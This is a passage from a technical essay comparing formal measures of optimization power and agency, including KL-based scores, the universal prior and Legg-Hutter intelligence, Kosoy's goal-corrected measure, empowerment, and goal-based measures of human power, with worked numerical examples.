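6. Convex-linearity: a 30/70 mixture of two distributions scores 30 percent of the first score plus 70 percent of the second, and likewise for other mixtures.

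A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name.

Optimization power meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. With equal weights on three outcomes, it ranks an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes above getting the middle one for certain, even when the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 and the gamble has the lower expected utility. Leaving the default unchanged still scores an average of 0.72 bits. If the middle outcome's utility gradually rises to 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

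Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* describes every score that meets all six. Each can be written as

score = (E_pa[u] − E_p[u]) / k,

where k is a positive unit that may depend on p and u. Doubling every utility must double k, and adding a constant must leave k alone.

The proof starts from convex-linearity. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score must be the probability-weighted average of f(x), the score for getting outcome x for sure. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle outcome for sure has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. The two options must have equal scores, because otherwise the lower-scoring one could be improved slightly so that it had higher expected utility but still a lower score, which would violate strict monotonicity. So f(middle) lies three quarters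 of the way from f(worst) to f(best), just as the utility does. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, so f is u, scaled and shifted. Condition 4 sets the shift, since the default must average zero, and conditions 2 and 3 make the scaling factor cancel the arbitrary unit of u.

The conditions need a small correction to exclude agents who are indifferent to everything. If all utilities shrink toward zero by the same factor, condition 2 keeps the score of a good action fixed. But at zero, every outcome is equally good, so condition 4 requires a score of 0, which violates continuity.

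The default distribution still sets the zero, and it may also help set the unit. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests two units that use it: the standard deviation of utility under the default, and the distance from the default's expected utility to the maximum. Suppose a bad outcome is worth 0, a good one is worth 1, and a system reaches the good one with probability 0.9.

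| Score | Good has default probability 0.5 | Good has default probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected utility, with the best-to-worst gap as unit | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gain divided by the default's expected utility (Altair's idea) | 0.80 | 8.00 |

The first three scores fit the proposition, at least when the default leaves some uncertainty and room for improvement. All three are higher for the second feat, ranging from slightly higher to more than three times as high. The fourth score fails condition 3. The unit in the first row also has a weakness, because adding an impossible outcome worth −999 would make the gap a thousand times wider and reduce the score from 0.40 to 0.0004.

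For a given utility function, these scores rank actions in the same order whatever the default or unit. That makes them more robust than average optimization power, whose ranking of gambles depends on the default, but their ranking is the same as that of expected utility. MacDermott and Oldenziel called the result moderately strong evidence that nothing meeting the six conditions can be interesting, but left open whether some subtle choice of k might be interesting.

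### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from KL divergence as a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, for good or ill. The action then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well:

score = the minimum of D(p′‖p) over all distributions p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_pa[u].

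Any disturbance beyond that is wasted. If expected utility falls below its default level, the score is negative, and its size is the least divergence needed to bring expected utility back to that level.

*Optimisation Measures* writes the divergence in the other order, D(p‖p′), and shows that the resulting score meets the first five conditions. In that order, however, making the best outcome certain gives an infinite score if any worse outcome had a nonzero default probability. With D(p′‖p), the score for making the best outcome certain is −log₂ of that outcome's default probability, which agrees with optimization power. However, this score, too, can jump when another outcome ties with a best outcome that was already certain.

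With D(p′‖p), the minimum has a simple form. Let c be the expected utility to match, somewhere between the default's and the maximum. The least disturbing distribution is the default reweighted by an exponential of utility:

q(x) = p(x) e^(βu(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β is the positive number that gives q an expected utility of exactly c. To see why, take any competitor r. Since ln(q/p) = βu − ln Z, the divergence of r from the default, in nats, is

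D(r‖p) = D(r‖q) + β E_r[u] − ln Z.

A competitor r that does at least as well has E_r[u] ≥ c, so its divergence is at least βc − ln Z. Only r = q achieves that minimum, because D(r‖q) is positive for every other r.

In a simple example, the bad outcome has utility 0 and the good outcome has utility 1. The good outcome has a default probability of 0.5, and the system reaches it with probability 0.9. The odds of success rise from 1 to 9, so e^β = 9 and Z = 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. The score is 0.9 ln 9 − ln 5 = 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. If the default probability is 0.1 instead, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, so e^β = 81, Z = 9, and the score is 2.54 bits.

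With three outcomes, unlike with two, a distribution can disturb the default more than its expected utility requires. Take utilities 0, 3 and 4, again with equal default probabilities. Producing the middle outcome for certain disturbs the default by 1.58 bits. A distribution with probabilities of about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48 has the same expected utility but disturbs the default by only 0.12 bits, so the certain middle outcome scores 0.12. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has slightly lower expected utility than the default and scores −0.02, although optimization power ranked it above the certain middle outcome.

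The reweighted default is a softmax with p in place of the counting measure. Using p removes the Jacobian problem, since KL divergence doesn't depend on coordinates, and the arbitrary unit, since doubling every utility just halves β. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) similarly treats the resources a decision-maker uses as an information cost. AI developers make a related trade-off when they penalize a model in training for drifting from its original behavior.

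The default is still a free choice. Suppose a factory is meant to make cubes with sides of at most half a foot, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The score is 0.53 bits if the default is uniform in length, 1.37 if it is uniform in area and 2.25 if it is uniform in volume.

Without convex-linearity, a system's score can no longer be computed by averaging scores for single outcomes. If the good outcome has a default probability of 0.5, certain success scores 1 bit and the default scores 0. A system that guarantees success four times in five and otherwise leaves things to the default reaches the good outcome with probability 0.9. The weighted average of the two scores is 0.8 bits, but the system scores 0.53.

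### Difficulty and desirability

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* rejected conditions 4 and 5. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, even though the robbery is harder to carry out. Garrabrant's measure also scores the job higher, as does optimization power when both results are certain.

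The reply conceded that measuring difficulty was reasonable, but argued that one may want to credit only useful optimization. For example, being able to commit robbery isn't very impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much from it. It also suggested that a very desirable result may indicate how wide a range of options a person had. That seems a weak indicator, since someone's only option could be excellent.

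Improbability also doesn't track physical effort. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and ten heavy rocks. If every arrangement is equally likely, filling the top row is as improbable as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth replied that the extra energy could have achieved something elsewhere, so a description of the wider world would include that lost opportunity. The commenter then compared turning one huge stone die to a chosen face with setting a thousand small dice, where both tasks take the same energy. Under a uniform measure, setting the huge die counts as 2.6 bits and setting the small dice as about 2,585.

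## Simplicity as the base measure: the universal prior

The weights so far came from counting outcomes or estimating what would otherwise have happened, but they can also come from computation. Suppose a computer reads its program from a tape of random bits, each set by a fair coin flip. A given ℓ-bit program then has probability 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program has probability 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has half that. The weight of an output is the probability that the computer produces it from such a tape.

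This weighting is the universal prior. The computer has to be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer. No complete program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a method of prediction. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) connects it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

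Under the universal prior, the weight of an output x is, up to a constant factor, 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The task of printing ten million matching bits scored 9,999,999 bits under a uniform measure. If a 50-bit program can print ten million zeros, success at the same task scores at most 50 bits under the universal prior.

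Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that if an unknown program generated an object, it is more natural to treat programs equally than to treat outputs equally. Weighting outputs equally puts almost all the weight on patternless ones. They also argue that the universal prior, unlike the uniform measure, changes little when outcomes are regrouped. If a k-bit program sorts detailed outcomes into groups, applying the universal prior directly to the groups gives each one roughly the total weight of its members, within a factor of about 2^k times a constant. Cubing a number takes a short program, so the choice between length and volume matters much less than it did under the uniform measure in the cube factory example. With only eight outcomes, though, even a factor of 2^20 would swamp the differences between their weights.

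### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put this weighting on environments in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An environment is a program that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter also wanted to avoid the cultural bias of ordinary intelligence tests, and computation seemed to them a more fundamental starting point than anyone's list of questions.

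The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. If the shortest program for chess has 300 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^−300 to the score. A simple learner that picks up basic regularities in many environments scores higher. AIXI, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the universal prior, gets the highest score. No computer can calculate K exactly, so one can only approximate AIXI and the score.

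The weighting favors easy tests. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cutoff is debatable, but Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already argued more generally that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. He noted that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, applies to answers, whereas the programs here are questions, and longer programs pose harder ones. But infinitely many environments must share a finite total weight, so sufficiently complex ones must get very little.

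### What equal weights would do

Hibbard proved that weighting a finite list of environments equally can make the score useless. If the list contains all environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and one that acts at random both score 0.5.

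For any state, action and pair of possible rewards, the proof matches each environment that gives one reward with an otherwise identical environment that gives the other. An agent can't tell the two environments apart before the reward arrives, and it never returns to that state to use what it learned. So each reward is equally likely at each step, whatever the agent does. Hibbard thought the physical universe also never returns to the same state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. A useful measure therefore needs unequal weights that let an agent predict the future from the past.

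The universal prior supplies some of the missing structure. Everitt and colleagues studied algorithms that search for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. If all functions have equal weight, no algorithm does better on average than trying points at random (the "no free lunch" theorem), but under the universal prior some algorithms do better than others once there are enough points to search.

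The proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. A function with its needle at the first of N points has a complexity of at most some constant c, however large N is. But there are too few short programs to describe every position, so at least one needle function has a complexity of at least log₂ N − 1. When N exceeds 2^(c+1), the two functions must have different weights, which is enough for a free lunch. The constant c depends on the computer used to define the prior. The proof requires about two million points if c is 20 bits and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ if c is 100 bits.

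The advantage of some algorithms over others (the "free lunch") may also be small. Needle functions are simple to describe but hard to search, since any algorithm needs about N/2 tries on average when the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. The universal prior gives these functions enough weight that the expected number of tries grows in proportion to N under any strategy. The constant of proportionality can be tiny, so algorithms may still differ greatly in practice.

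### The invariance theorem

Let K₁ and K₂ be complexities on two universal machines. The second machine can imitate the first if it reads a translation program before the program it is supposed to run. If that translator has c bits, then

K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c for every x.

A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, which completes the invariance theorem. If neither translator is longer than c bits, no weight 2^−K(x) changes by more than a factor of 2^c. Yudkowsky's score, computed by adding up these weights without rescaling them, therefore changes by at most c bits. This is much better than with arbitrary full-support measures, where a change of measure could multiply a score by any factor.

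However, c is constant only for a given pair of machines, and it has no upper limit across all pairs. For example, one can build a universal machine that prints the complete works of Shakespeare when given the program 1 and requires every other program to start with a million zeros. On that machine, producing the complete works counts as about one bit.

Even a small c can reverse a Legg-Hutter ranking. Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B. In one environment, it gets a reward of 1 if its first press is A, and nothing otherwise. In the other, its first press must be B instead. On a certain machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 2 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A second machine runs every program as the first does, except that it swaps the labels of the buttons.

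| Reward from these two environments | Always press A | Always press B |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Machine with swapped labels | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The swap also turns every other environment into its mirror image, so the two policies exchange full scores, and whichever scores higher on the original machine scores lower on the other. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

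The theorem guarantees little about how Υ ranks agents, because Υ is a weighted sum rather than a logarithm. Scores in bits shift by at most c, so two scores keep their order if they differ by more than 2c. Legg-Hutter scores can each change by a factor of up to 2^c, so their order is guaranteed only if one is more than 2^(2c) times the other. With c = 10, logarithmic scores must differ by more than 20 bits, whereas for Υ the lower score must be less than a millionth of the higher.

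### Machines built to mislead

Hibbard showed how to make a single environment dominate. For example, one can build a machine that runs chess when the program is the single digit 1 and requires every other working program to begin with 20 zeros. Chess then has a weight of 0.5, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. If Deep Blue collects all the reward available in chess, it scores at least 0.5, while a versatile learner that collects a tenth of that reward scores about 0.05.

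Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and built priors that paralyze AIXI itself. Such a prior can be built for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees any evidence against this environment, because it looks just like a normal one. If the weight is large enough, AIXI expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

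It follows that an AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, also scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. If the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, there is a machine on which all policies tie. Each program for that machine begins with a string that scrambles the agent's actions, and since all scrambling strings are equally likely, the actions don't affect the expected reward. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

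### Kosoy's correction for the goal

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses the universal prior differently. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy proposes several closely related measures of how agentic a policy is. One variant draws a rival policy at random from the universal prior and asks how likely it is to do at least as well as π. For a goal U and a machine M that defines the agent's beliefs about its environment, the score is

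−log₂ Pr[random policy does at least as well as π] − K(U, M).

The final score is the highest value over all goals and all such machines. The second term is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes both U and M, so a contrived interpretation of the agent incurs a larger penalty.

With the goal and the beliefs fixed, the second term is a constant and the first is Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and the universal prior as the base measure. Kosoy pointed this out in a comment on *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, calling the two "essentially the same". Kosoy also recommended correcting for the goal's complexity when comparing different goals.

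For example, a 500-bit planning algorithm might contain a description of its goal. Any other algorithm that does as well must also contain the goal in some form, so a complicated goal makes success less likely under this prior, even if the planning is no better. In the table, the goal's length stands for the whole correction, and the numbers are rounded.

| Policy | Improbability in bits | Length of goal in bits | Corrected score |
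|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a simple goal | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Same planner with a complicated goal | 5,500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Random list of moves, with the goal of making exactly those moves | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Without the correction, the random list scores higher than the planner with a simple goal. Yudkowsky's requirement that a preference shorten the description of what happens serves the same purpose, but here the penalty is part of the formula.

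The correction works only with the simplicity prior. A commenter on *PreDCA Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol* asked what would happen if all action sequences had equal weight. Suppose a 1,000-bit program chooses one of four actions at each of 10,000 steps. A random sequence matches all its choices with probability 2^−20,000. The goal "act exactly like this program" takes only about 1,000 bits to describe, so this trivial goal scores about 19,000 bits. Under the universal prior, a random policy is this program with probability about 2^−1,000, so the score falls to about zero. The same post uses the formula to infer goals, giving higher probability to goals with higher corrected scores. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports that Orseau and colleagues also put a universal prior over utility functions to tell agents from devices.

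Kosoy's measure handles the paralyzed AIXI better than Υ does. Because it searches over the machines that might define an agent's beliefs, it can treat AIXI as a competent agent with strange fears and lower its score according to how long the description of those fears is. The choice of machine for measuring program length can then change the score by at most a constant. This limit no longer holds if the agent's beliefs must come from one fixed machine. Even when it holds, the constant can exceed the 500 bits that separate the planner from the random list.

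Whichever machine is chosen, the measure can also give a powerful optimizer a low score. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so its score for a given goal can't be much higher than its own complexity minus the goal's. Exhaustive search through possible plans takes only a short program, even if it runs for an unimaginably long time, because a few symbols can specify a huge number of steps. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda raised this worry. Kosoy agreed, called the unbounded measure a toy model, and suggested a complexity measure that also counts computation. That requires deciding how many bits to add for each doubling of the running time.

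### Attempts to choose the machine

Two proposals for avoiding these problems by choosing a natural machine fall short. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of internal states and symbols. That would exclude a machine with Shakespeare built in, but not one that swaps two button labels, because the swap leaves both numbers unchanged. Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines that would give more weight to those that others can simulate with short translators, but Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

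One could instead require short translators to and from some trusted machine, but the lengths Leike and Hutter calculated for their own bad machines show that this test is weaker than it sounds. Running the trusted machine on the one that paralyzes AIXI takes about 7 extra bits when the threshold is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that AIXI won't abandon, but that description is very short if the policy is "do nothing". The machine that makes all policies tie is easier to exclude, because one of its translators needs a bit for every step of the agent's life. Somebody also still has to choose the trusted machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

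I think physical limits help rule out the most extreme choices of machine, because nobody could build one with an absurdly long list of special cases. But anyone can rewire two buttons, and a prior that favors inactivity needs only a short extra program.

In prediction, the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. When the universal prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most a constant times the sequence's complexity in errors, so switching machines adds only a limited number of errors, even over an infinite sequence. An agent that chooses actions doesn't have this guarantee. If it never presses B because it expects a bad outcome, it never collects the data that would correct that expectation. More evidence also doesn't reduce Υ's dependence on the machine, because Υ averages over hypothetical environments and doesn't use data from the real one.

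Hibbard's solution gives up some generality by writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum keeps a handful of tiny programs from dominating, and the maximum allows complex environments to have more weight than simple ones. He included numerical operations to bias the tests toward the physical world, where similar actions often have similar results. These choices make rigging harder, but the language and length limits still affect the score, and their justification now depends on what our world is like rather than on the neutrality of computation.

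The more recent *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects that Legg and Hutter's measure counts only reward, so an agent that is very effective at pursuing something else can score poorly. It suggests measuring how well an agent achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. Defining "almost any goal" again requires a weighting, this time over goals, and the post warns that a maximally noncommittal distribution depends on how one parameterizes the possibilities.

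## Empowerment: removing the action distribution by maximizing over it

A system that can bring about many different results is well placed to pursue whatever goals it later has. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which is useful to own even when there is no bottle to open. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this ability in 2005 and called it empowerment. Calculating it requires no goal, utility function or preference ordering.

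Let A be the agent's action and S the reading of its sensors some time later. The world fixes p(s|a), the probability of each reading after each action, and information theorists call such a table a channel. The mutual information I(A;S) depends on the channel, but also on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value that any distribution over actions can give:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S).

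This maximum is the channel capacity, which Shannon introduced as the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. When A stands for a sequence of n actions, the result is n-step empowerment.

The switch and lamp from earlier, for example, have an empowerment of 1 bit even if the switch stays up 99 percent of the time.

If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues computed it for a 10-by-10 maze in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

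### One action in a hundred

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why empowerment maximizes over action distributions instead of weighting actions equally. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which the first 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. With equal weights, the agent reaches state 2 only 1% of the time, and the mutual information between action and resulting state is about 0.056 nats. The channel capacity is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the agent can choose between two outcomes. The maximizing distribution gives the last action a probability of one half and divides the other half among the remaining 99 in any way.

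Equal weighting gets worse as plans get longer. In another of their examples, an agent with two actions can fall into a state it can never leave. After one step, the effective number of results (e raised to the mutual information in nats) is 2 under either weighting. After five steps, nearly all of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap, and the effective number falls to 1.14 under equal weights but stays at 2 under the maximizing distribution.

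The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting points also work, as long as no action starts at zero.
2. Compute the average distribution of results under these probabilities.
3. For each action, compute the KL divergence, in nats, of its own distribution of results from that average.
4. Multiply each action's probability by e raised to its divergence, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
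5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, one round is enough. The last action has a divergence of ln 100, so its weight rises from 0.01 to 1. Each of the others has a divergence of ln(1/0.99), so their combined weight rises from 0.99 to 1. Rescaling then gives each result a probability of one half. Noisy channels usually take more rounds. Long plans also require much more computation, because five actions over ten steps already give almost ten million sequences.

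The base measure on actions is thus an output of the formula, so nobody has to defend equal weights or say what counts as a random action for a forest fire or a car. But the score contains no information about what the agent does. Salge and colleagues stress that the maximizing distribution isn't a forecast of behavior. An agent that takes action 1 every day has the same empowerment as one that purposefully switches between the two results.

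### What leaves the score alone

Renaming the actions or the sensor readings one-to-one doesn't change empowerment, because mutual information does not depend on labels. Duplicating an action doesn't change it either, since the copies share the original's probability. Nor does adding an action that picks at random among existing ones. For example, if there are two buttons with different results and a third is added that flips a coin between them, the mutual information under equal weights falls from 1 bit to 0.67, but the empowerment stays at 1 bit.

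Empowerment also handles some regroupings of outcomes well. Earlier, splitting the worst outcome into a hundred varieties of failure added bits whenever someone reset the weights to be equal. The same split adds nothing to empowerment if chance alone decides which variety occurs. Empowerment rises only if the agent can influence which variety occurs and detect it with its sensors.

### Sensors, horizons and what the agent knows

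Empowerment depends heavily on what the agent's sensors report, even when the physics and available actions stay the same. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid and let the agent push it. If the sensors report only the agent's position, every square has the same empowerment. If they also report the box's position, squares near the box have higher empowerment, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places.

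More detailed sensors don't always help to tell good positions from bad ones. If the sensors also record every past action, every sequence of actions produces a different reading, and every square gets the same maximal score. Long horizons can have the same effect. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. With a single step, a tiny cell whose walls are just out of reach scores the same as an open field. Salge and colleagues call the problem of too much knowledge and power the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", and leave open what level of resolution is right.

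Computing empowerment for an agent that doesn't know its starting state also requires a weighting over the possible states. Suppose pushing a lever moves a cart left on half of all days and right on the other half, and pulling it does the opposite. An agent that knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment. For an agent that doesn't know, the channel is the average of the two cases, so the cart is equally likely to go either way whatever the agent does, and its empowerment is zero. If one kind of day is more common, the uninformed agent's empowerment is between 0 and 1 bit. Learning more about the starting state never lowers average empowerment.

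### Why continuous systems need noise

In a deterministic world with continuous quantities, pushing a cart slightly harder leaves it in a slightly different place. An ideal sensor can distinguish the two places however close they are. An agent with 1,000 different pushes would then have log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits of empowerment wherever each of those pushes has a different effect. An agent that can choose any push in a range would have infinite empowerment.

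Jung and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to deterministic simulations, and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. Engineers can measure this noise in a real robot, but whoever builds a simulation has to choose it.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the sensor reading is the action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the average squared size of the action, its power, can be at most 1. The capacity is

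½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²).

Noise of 0.1 gives 3.33 bits, and noise of 0.01 gives 6.64 bits. Every further tenfold reduction adds about 3.32 bits, without limit.

If less noise added the same number of bits everywhere, comparisons between positions would survive. Often they don't. Say that in position X an agent can influence one direction of motion, with a gain of 10, and in position Y it can influence two independent directions, with a gain of 4 each. Each direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + gain × power ÷ noise variance), and the agent divides its power between directions as well as it can. With a noise variance of 1, the scores in bits are:

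| Total power | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 4.39 |

A weak agent does better in X and a strong one in Y. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so assuming a sensor ten times as precise also reverses the ranking when the power stays at 0.1.

Salge and colleagues report a reversal of this kind in a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. With a weak motor, the hanging position has low empowerment, and a controller that always moves toward higher empowerment swings the pendulum upright. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high empowerment appears around the hanging position, and in some runs the controller leaves the pendulum there.

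Dividing the sensor's range into bins also keeps the score finite, but it creates patterns that aren't in the world. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 along a line where every point is alike, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach a position that rounds to 1 or one that rounds to 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach only positions that round to 1, so it has none.

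Bins also bring back the problem of the cube factory. Suppose one machine can make cubes with any side below half a foot, and another can make cubes with any side from half a foot to a foot. A gauge that shows length in steps of 0.1 gives each machine five possible readings, or 2.32 bits. A gauge that shows volume in steps of 0.1 gives the first machine two readings (1 bit) and the second machine nine (3.17 bits). The scores change because the volume gauge assumes that equal steps of volume are equally easy to tell apart. Empowerment removes the uniform measure over actions, but the bins reintroduce one as uniform resolution.

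### Two responses from 2026

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, deal with the problem by asking for disclosure. They propose measuring empowerment per joule and call the resulting numbers "benchmark-relative rather than universal". They ask anyone who publishes such a number to state the boundary of the system, the noise or coarse-graining, the horizon, how the system resets between trials, and which energy uses count. This allows a fair comparison of two robots on one benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether another benchmark would reverse their ranking.

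In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) include these choices in the formula by giving each agent a matrix that selects which parts of its future state count, a fixed amount of observation noise and a power budget. In one simulation, an elastic tendon connects two pendulums, and each agent senses only its own angle. A pendulum with a much stronger motor tends to hold itself upright and restrain the other, but both can get upright when their motors are similar in strength.

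Another simulation has a flock of 125 agents that each sense only their own heading. By default the agents align, but when each one maximizes its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that travel in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbors as possible and formed a single, cohesive flock. Shah and colleagues say the choice of sensor matters, and it may well explain the contrast. But the two models also differ in their actions and in how they calculate the future, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor.

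### Power as the ability to reach goals

Empowerment counts all influence, including influence that nobody has any use for, even when everyone agrees fully on sensors and noise. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to protect and increase the power of the people around them, and they think this power should mean the ability to attain goals.

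They start from a goal family, which is the set of goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they wanted. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals in the family.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than an equal total of uncertain success. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms and favor ζ = 2. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, much as with empowerment. But if a fair coin flip determines which of two goals is reached, whatever the person does, then with ζ = 2 the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 and the person has −1 bit, while their empowerment would be zero.

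Unlike empowerment, individual power takes human error into account. If a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, then with ζ = 2 their power is greatest when the menu has 19 options. Beyond that point, mistakes reduce their power more than the added choice increases it. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would keep adding options forever.

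This realism requires a model of how the person would act to pursue each goal, which reintroduces an assumption about actions. If the model assumes the person is perfectly rational, each C(g) is a maximum over actions, taken separately for each goal. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step problem where every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1, a rational person's individual power is at least as large as their empowerment. For example, if each of two buttons produces its intended result nine times in ten and the other button's result otherwise, individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

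### A chain from attainment to capacity

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects the two measures through a third, goal revelation. Suppose an observer knows the N goals a person might have and considers them equally likely. The observer watches the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps and tries to infer the person's goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states, which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal and can't exceed log₂ N.

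Their main theorem, published in November 2026, puts four quantities in order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment.

The first inequality assumes that no sequence of states satisfies two goals at once. If people usually reach the goal they pursue, the observer can do well by guessing that whatever goal the person reached was the one they wanted. The probability e of a wrong guess is at most 1 − 2^I/N. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can remain, and the floor is

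log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e set to 1 − 2^I/N,

where h(e) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. With two goals, each attainable 90 percent of the time, and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits. As individual power approaches its maximum of log₂ N, so does the floor.

The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The proof can't use the ordinary data-processing inequality, because people react to what they see, so their actions also carry information about earlier states. The information theorist James Massey defined directed information to handle this feedback. It sums, over all steps, the information the actions so far provide about the next state, given the states before it.

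The last inequality follows from the definition of empowerment, here in a version that lets later actions depend on earlier results. Empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of acting, including the person's actual one, so the value for the actual one can't exceed it.

Under the theorem, high individual power guarantees high revelation and high empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about individual power or revelation.

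### Nine bits of useless influence

To prove this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a central hall who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. The hall also has a board with seven toggle switches that affect nothing else. A robot chooses whether to let the toggles respond and keep the rooms closed, or to open the rooms and freeze the toggles.

With the toggles working, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step. These eight distinguishable options give 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times or never enter any, which gives 13 histories.

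| | Toggles work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the desired room | 0 | 1 |

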